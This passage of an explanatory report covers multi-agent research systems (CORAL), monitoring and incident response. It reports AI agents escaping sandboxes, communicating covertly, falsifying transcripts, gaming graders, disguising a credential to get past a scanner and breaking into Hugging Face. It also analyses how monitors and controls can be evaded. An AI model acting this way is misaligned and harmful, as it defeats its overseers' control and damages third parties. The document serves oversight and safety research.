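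The *reflect* prompt comes after every evaluation and asks the agent to write a note about what changed the score, what surprised it, how confident it is and what it will try next. The *consolidate* prompt comes after every ten evaluations across the whole team and asks for a summary of the shared notes, a list of open questions, and skills based on techniques that have proved effective.

The manager sends the *pivot* prompt when an agent has made five evaluations in a row without beating its own best score. The prompt states that the agent is probably stuck and should study the best attempts, especially other agents', choose a fundamentally different method and start from the best version so far. If the stall continues, the manager repeats the prompt after another five evaluations.

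Suppose agent-2 last improves the tree-walking program at its third evaluation. (The scores are invented, and the table leaves out the consolidate prompt, which depends on the team's total.)

| Agent-2's evaluation | Cycles | Evaluations since last improvement | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,210 | 0 | Reflect |
| 4 | 1,216 | 1 | Reflect |
| 5 | 1,210 | 2 | Reflect |
| 6 | 1,230 | 3 | Reflect |
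| 7 | 1,212 | 4 | Reflect |
| 8 | 1,225 | 5 | Reflect and pivot |
| 9–12 | No improvement | 6–9 | Reflect each time |
| 13 | 1,219 | 10 | Reflect and pivot |

Evaluation 5 equals the record but doesn't beat it, so the count continues. If agent-2 had reached 1,209 cycles at evaluation 10, the count would have reset to zero, and the next pivot prompt could not have come before evaluation 15.

Qu and colleagues want to stop agents from getting stuck on tiny optimizations, but an agent that makes a tiny gain every fourth evaluation will never receive the pivot prompt. A rule that required a minimum gain over, say, ten evaluations would catch such an agent.

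The rule can also interrupt a good idea, because a new method often starts out worse than a polished old one. If agent-2 changes its approach after evaluation 8 and needs seven submissions to beat its old record, it receives a prompt at evaluation 13 to change direction again.

Five failures in a row can also be weaker evidence of a problem late in a search than early on. Suppose each submission independently has a 43% chance of improving the agent's best score, the rate for one agent on this program. Five straight failures then have a probability of 0.57⁵, or 6%, and probably indicate a real problem. At 9%, the rate for the team of four, the probability is 0.91⁵, or 62%. Late in a difficult search, a healthy agent would therefore get the pivot prompt repeatedly.

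### A safeguard that agents can adjust

CORAL lets agents change when prompts arrive and add prompts of their own. For example, an agent can ask for a note after every third evaluation if one after every evaluation is too many. This is sensible because an agent may choose more useful times for interruptions than a fixed rule would, and every interruption uses tokens.

CORAL's commands prevent agents from deleting the reflect and consolidate prompts. Qu and colleagues say this guarantees a minimum of shared knowledge, but they mention no upper limit on the interval between prompts. If there is none, an agent could effectively delete the reflect prompt by setting its interval to 10,000 evaluations.

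The pivot prompt, the one designed for an agent that is stuck, has no such protection. An agent convinced that its method is about to succeed needs the prompt most, but it also has the most reason to remove it, even without bad intentions.

The heartbeat prompts therefore work more as advice than as a safeguard. An operator who needs them to arrive should keep the settings where the agents can't change them and set a maximum interval between prompts. If a stall must have consequences, the manager also needs an action that doesn't depend on the agent's agreement, such as ending the session and starting a new one.

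It is also unclear how much the prompts help, because Qu and colleagues published no measurements of CORAL without them. Examples of agents that improved after a pivot prompt would be weak evidence, because an agent with a 9% chance of improving at each evaluation has a 38% chance of improving within five evaluations even if the prompt has no effect. A proper test would randomly withhold half of the pivot prompts and compare how agents perform afterward with and without them.

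### Lost context and recovery time

An agent may drift because it loses information it had earlier. Jianshu She simulated sessions of up to 200 turns and counted how many key messages remained in the context under different methods.

| Method | After 50 turns | After 100 turns | After 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 100% | 52% | 23% |
| Remove the oldest messages | 85% | 44% | 19% |
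| Summaries in the style of MemGPT, an earlier system | 85% | 72% | 65% |
| AgentRM | 100% | 100% | 99% |

AgentRM scores each message by its age, its importance and whether it contains decisions or structured data. When space runs out, it summarizes important messages and keeps their full text in storage. At 200 turns, the summaries used 34,330 tokens, twice as many as MemGPT. AgentRM's near-perfect result may partly reflect the test's design, because AgentRM gives extra weight to messages with key information and the test counts those messages.

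The figures measure what stays in the context, but an agent can still ignore a message that is there. They support CORAL's practice of writing notes during the run, since notes remain available however long the session becomes, though notes can also preserve errors.

Measured recovery times depend heavily on what the system has to rebuild. In live runs by Zhang and colleagues, deleting and rebuilding a sandbox took about two seconds on average for software tasks and four for scientific ones, but these deletions were planned and all the necessary files were already saved. Zheng and colleagues found that starting a new container and the agent software took up 31% to 48% of total task time, mostly because the container images were large. After a crash, restarting the agent inside its existing container is therefore much quicker, if the container is still sound.

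Besides restarting, an agent that crashes between two evaluations may have to repeat any work it hadn't saved, and a fresh session has to reread the task, the leaderboard and the notes. Frequent saving reduces the repeated work, and CORAL's reflect prompt helps by making the agent software save the session after every evaluation.

These checks all test whether an agent can work and is making progress. The agents in AISI's tests that took unsanctioned actions against real people were running normally and pursuing their assigned challenges. A manager checking only for crashes, hangs and stalls would have had no reason to interrupt them.

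## How agents are monitored and who steps in

A monitor has to read an agent's actions to catch it working steadily at the wrong thing, and somebody needs the authority to act on what the monitor finds. In June 2026, a security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's agents, and the staff on call let the run continue. Two weeks after the alert, the agents broke into another company's systems.

### What a monitor can observe

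| Evidence | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The commands the agent requested | What a script does once it is running |
| File changes | What the agent altered | Files it only read; changes it later undid |
| Network traffic | The addresses it contacted and how much it sent | Misuse of a permitted service |
| Messages between agents | Requests, plans and shared discoveries | Channels that nobody knows about |
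| Written reasoning | Often the purpose of an action | Purposes the model doesn't write down |

When an agent downloads a file from a software package server, the tool call and the network traffic can both look normal even if the agent wrote in its reasoning that it hoped to find a message from another agent.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that doesn't. The agents in the July incident were very monitorable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that planned in detail how to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning.

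METR suspects this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If a grader punished a model for writing about cheating, the model might learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Reasoning is good evidence only if developers follow such a rule, and people using someone else's model can't check whether they do.

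Developers can also use *activation probes*, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Probes don't depend on what the model writes, but they require access to its internals, which most people who run agent teams don't have.

CORAL's dashboard shows the team's scores, the agents' logs and their notes. A viewer could notice a score that has stopped improving, a log that has stopped growing, or a sudden jump in the score that is worth checking. They might also learn from the notes that an agent has found a fault in the grader and recommended that the others exploit it.

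The dashboard gives no independent view of network connections or background processes. A viewer would learn that an agent had opened another agent's drafts only by finding the command in the log. Together, the four agents on the tree-walking program submitted about one attempt every 27 seconds, so nobody could have read them all as they came in. An altered attempt file would look like any other, because the dashboard has no separate record to compare it with.

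### From single actions to sequences

Most controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden commands and prompting the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this approach failed with an internal model that could work for very long periods.

In one case, the model was working on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions were to submit publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. An hour of failed attempts shows that the agent is looking for a way out, but a control that checks each action separately counts every failed attempt as a success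 for the sandbox.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated them. A scanner stopped it because a command contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential and continued. It wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it did this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of an agent's actions and reasoning. It checks whether an action is allowed and also what outcome the sequence of actions is working toward.

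A simple calculation shows what a sequence adds. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains an attempt to get around a safeguard, so the odds are 1 to 999. Suppose also that a certain kind of step is twice as common in such sessions as in ordinary ones. After *n* independent steps of this kind, the odds are

2ⁿ / 999.

One step raises the probability to only 0.2%, which doesn't justify an alert. Ten steps raise it to 51%. (Ordinary steps in between would lower it again.)

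If ten agents each take one of these steps, a monitor that reads every session separately finds ten sessions at 0.2% and raises no alert. In the July incident, one agent found 14 exposed user credentials and posted them where other agents could use them. METR sampled 30 agents, nine of which had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. To detect harm divided up this way, a monitor has to link sessions by what they share, such as a credential, file or outside address.

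OpenAI tested its trajectory monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. OpenAI gives no figures, and the model may not have attempted the same thing in the replay. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine. The "low severity" rating fits the outcome better than the attempt, because the command timed out before it ran.

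### Records that agents cannot change

Monitors and investigators depend on records that agents may try to falsify. Many agents in the July incident believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained tool calls in which the recorded command was not the one that ran.

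All the falsified calls METR found were small, obvious tests, though METR can't rule out subtler ones. The agents were also wrong about the grader, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained their answers.

OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two accounts may refer to different attempts or logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

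OpenAI's guidelines for training now recommend write-once storage, which accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Another method is to link the records. If *H* is a hash function and *rᵢ* is the *i*-th record, the system stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

with each record. Changing the fifth record then changes the fifth hash and every later one. The operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else, because an agent that controls the whole log could recalculate the chain.

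Neither method helps if the entry was false when the system stored it. The program that writes the record therefore has to run outside the agent's sandbox, and two independent records are better than one. For example, a gateway can log the command the model requested, while the host logs the program that actually started. A mismatch suggests that something has changed between the gateway and the host.

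CORAL's agents may be able to alter its records, so the simplest improvement would be for the gateway that handles model calls to send its log to another computer. The operator would then have a separate record of what the agents requested, but not of what their programs did.

### Five responses

| Response | Effect | Who can trigger it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The agent has to explain an action | A monitor or any observer | The agent keeps working and may answer falsely |
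| Block one action | A command doesn't run | A fixed rule or a reviewing model | The agent can look for another way |
| Pause | The session stops but keeps its context | A monitor; a person decides whether to resume | Background programs and other agents may continue |
| Revoke access | Keys or network routes stop working | The operator or security staff; a gateway under set rules | Agents may have other keys or find another route |
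| Stop the whole team | All sessions and sandboxes end | Staff on call; a program if nobody responds | Nothing recalls what the agents have already sent out |

The milder responses are easy to undo, so a program can trigger them without waiting for a person. Suppose a needless pause costs *C*, a harmful action that a pause would prevent costs *H*, and the probability that the alert is real is *p*. Pausing is worthwhile if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

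p > C / (C + H).

If a needless pause wastes $50 of work and the harm would cost $50,000, the monitor should pause the session whenever the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds 0.1%. Stopping a whole team costs more, so it requires stronger evidence unless the possible harm is also greater.

Pausing one agent is not enough if the problem is in shared memory, because the others can still read the same files. A stop command also works only on sessions the operator knows about. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved in the July incident, but on 29 July it found another version and shut that down too. OpenAI is developing tools that can stop evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's research systems, a model's output now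 stops within 35 seconds of an order.

### How many alerts people can review

About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorized communication that led to the July incident. Suppose a monitor checks a team of that size, each agent takes 60 actions an hour, and a person needs five minutes to review an alert. The false-alarm rates below are assumptions because OpenAI hasn't published a measured rate.

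| False alarms per 1,000 harmless actions | Alerts per hour, 4 agents | Alerts per hour, 1,200 agents | Reviewers for 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 720 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 72 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 7.2 | 1 |

With one false alarm per 1,000 actions, a CORAL team of four would interrupt a person about twice in an eight-hour night. The large team would keep six people busy without a break, and alerts would queue up whenever they came in bursts.

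Most of those alerts would be false. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor detects 90% of harmful actions, it would catch about 0.65 an hour and raise 72 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Reviewers who see that many false alarms will probably start to dismiss alerts quickly.

A second check can make the workload manageable. If an investigating model dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, people receive about 4.2 alerts an hour, of which one in seven is real. Reviewing them takes one person 21 minutes an hour, but the system now misses 19% of harmful actions instead of 10%.

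NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a similar monitoring system at OpenAI. Activation probes screen activity using little compute and are set to catch as much as possible. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads further back, reconstructs the events and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. The system alerts people when the evidence suggests they may need to intervene. Internal coding sessions and the training of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

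OpenAI also has the reviewing model check a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as harmless. This helps against persistent misconduct but does little against a single harmful act. One piece of activity has a 5% chance of being reviewed, but if an agent's misconduct is spread over 45 separately sampled pieces, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 90%.

### An alert two weeks early

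The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and switched off its usual safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all get software packages from one internal service.

The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussions the longer they were allowed to work.

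OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a request for it in the package service. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
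- On 27 June, a security tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and established that agents were using the package service both for messages and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the package service crash. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July.

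On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service and set up a new place to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged among about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but many joined because they thought it would help the others.

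Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents only on 20 July, a day after another internal alert.

Detection worked on 27 June, and responders realized during their investigation that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. That should have been reason enough to stop, though this is easier to see in hindsight because scanning a network may look like normal work in a hacking test. The information also didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response. According to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July they still didn't know that the message board existed or realize how important the communication was. They repaired a service that agents had broken into, but the agents still had the same tasks and reasons to cheat, and they found another weakness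 in it.

Agents can do a lot of damage in the hours between an alert and the response. The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and took control of a machine that the package service ran on.

### OpenAI's remedies

| What failed | What OpenAI changed or plans |
|---|---|
| A shared service gave isolated agents a place to write and a route to the internet | It removed the service from this research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing others |
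| Agents got out of their sandboxes | Risky code has to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the whole cluster |
| Monitoring of reasoning concentrated on internal coding, not research runs | It now covers training and evaluation of the most advanced models and all internal uses with tools |
| Staff had no clear rule for stopping a run | Set levels of severity, named decision-makers and a 30-minute limit |

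The time limit most directly addresses what happened on 27 June. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the security, safety and research teams can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause. On 19 July, it would have required one by about 13:00, before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

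OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the system works, because OpenAI improved it with this incident in mind. An incident in September was a better test. A model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the network settings, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later, when the model had already been online for some time.

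OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, reports findings including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These findings support OpenAI's decision to add layers instead of relying on a better sandbox. By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access, and a run now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

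OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safeguards before they continue any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. The documentation should eventually become a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI. The paper's guidelines cover only training, so they wouldn't apply to a company that runs a team of agents like CORAL's on a finished model.

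Some of OpenAI's remedies already existed in its products. The research runs had lacked the instructions and software that customers get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, running models with both could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100.

### Approval or interruption

An operator can require approval before an agent acts, or let it act and keep the power to interrupt. Of the two, only approval can reliably prevent an irreversible action. In September, eighteen minutes passed between a breach and its review, which is fast for a human response but more than enough time for an agent to publish a private file.

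Human approval is slow and takes a lot of attention. If each of four agents takes 60 actions an hour and 5% of them need approval, a person receives 12 requests an hour, all night. If each request waits five minutes on average, each agent spends about a quarter of its time waiting. People who have approved a hundred harmless requests may also stop reading new ones. Approving actions one at a time also does little to stop a harmful plan whose steps all look acceptable.

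OpenAI combines automated monitoring with user decisions. In its coding product, a second model can review tool calls that need extra permissions and either block them or ask the user. OpenAI reports that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested. For long sessions, the trajectory monitor pauses the agent, and the user decides whether it can continue.

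How well that arrangement works depends on what users do when a session pauses. If nearly all of them resume it without checking, the pause only delays the agent. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how often users looked into a pause, ended the session or simply resumed it.

It makes sense to require approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing, deleting data outside the workspace or using a new credential, and to supervise the rest. A CORAL run on the tree-walking program would need almost no approvals, because a well-built sandbox prevents the agents from doing anything irreversible. A team of agents that sends e-mail or changes a live database would need many more, and may not be able to work unattended.

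### Who investigates

A company can start investigating its own incident immediately. Its staff know the systems, have all the logs and can stop the damage while they work. But they have to judge their colleagues' decisions, and the company decides what to publish. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it. OpenAI promised a technical report and said that outside advisers and a board committee were involved in the review.

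OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, who spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Hiding the solutions better therefore wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

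OpenAI set the dates METR's investigation covered, limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning METR could quote, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR's researchers couldn't run the main model involved. Their investigation also didn't cover the earlier training, the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The decision of 27 June fell within the agreed dates but wasn't among the seven questions METR set out to answer. Only OpenAI has examined that decision, and it says its review of such processes is continuing.

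METR was also limited by the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At an average of two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full time. METR therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes noticed only much later, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR found no sign that its agents had lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

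METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a LessWrong forum post about the findings, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested the law should require it after serious incidents.

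OpenAI's cooperation with METR supports the case for voluntary access. OpenAI invited METR back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300 after the researchers pointed out gaps. METR worries that harsh treatment could discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and it acknowledges that this concern affected some of its decisions about the report. But this concern is also a good argument for requiring access by law, since investigators who don't depend on an invitation have less reason to be tactful. The company should still contain the damage and preserve the records, and outsiders should examine its staff's decisions.
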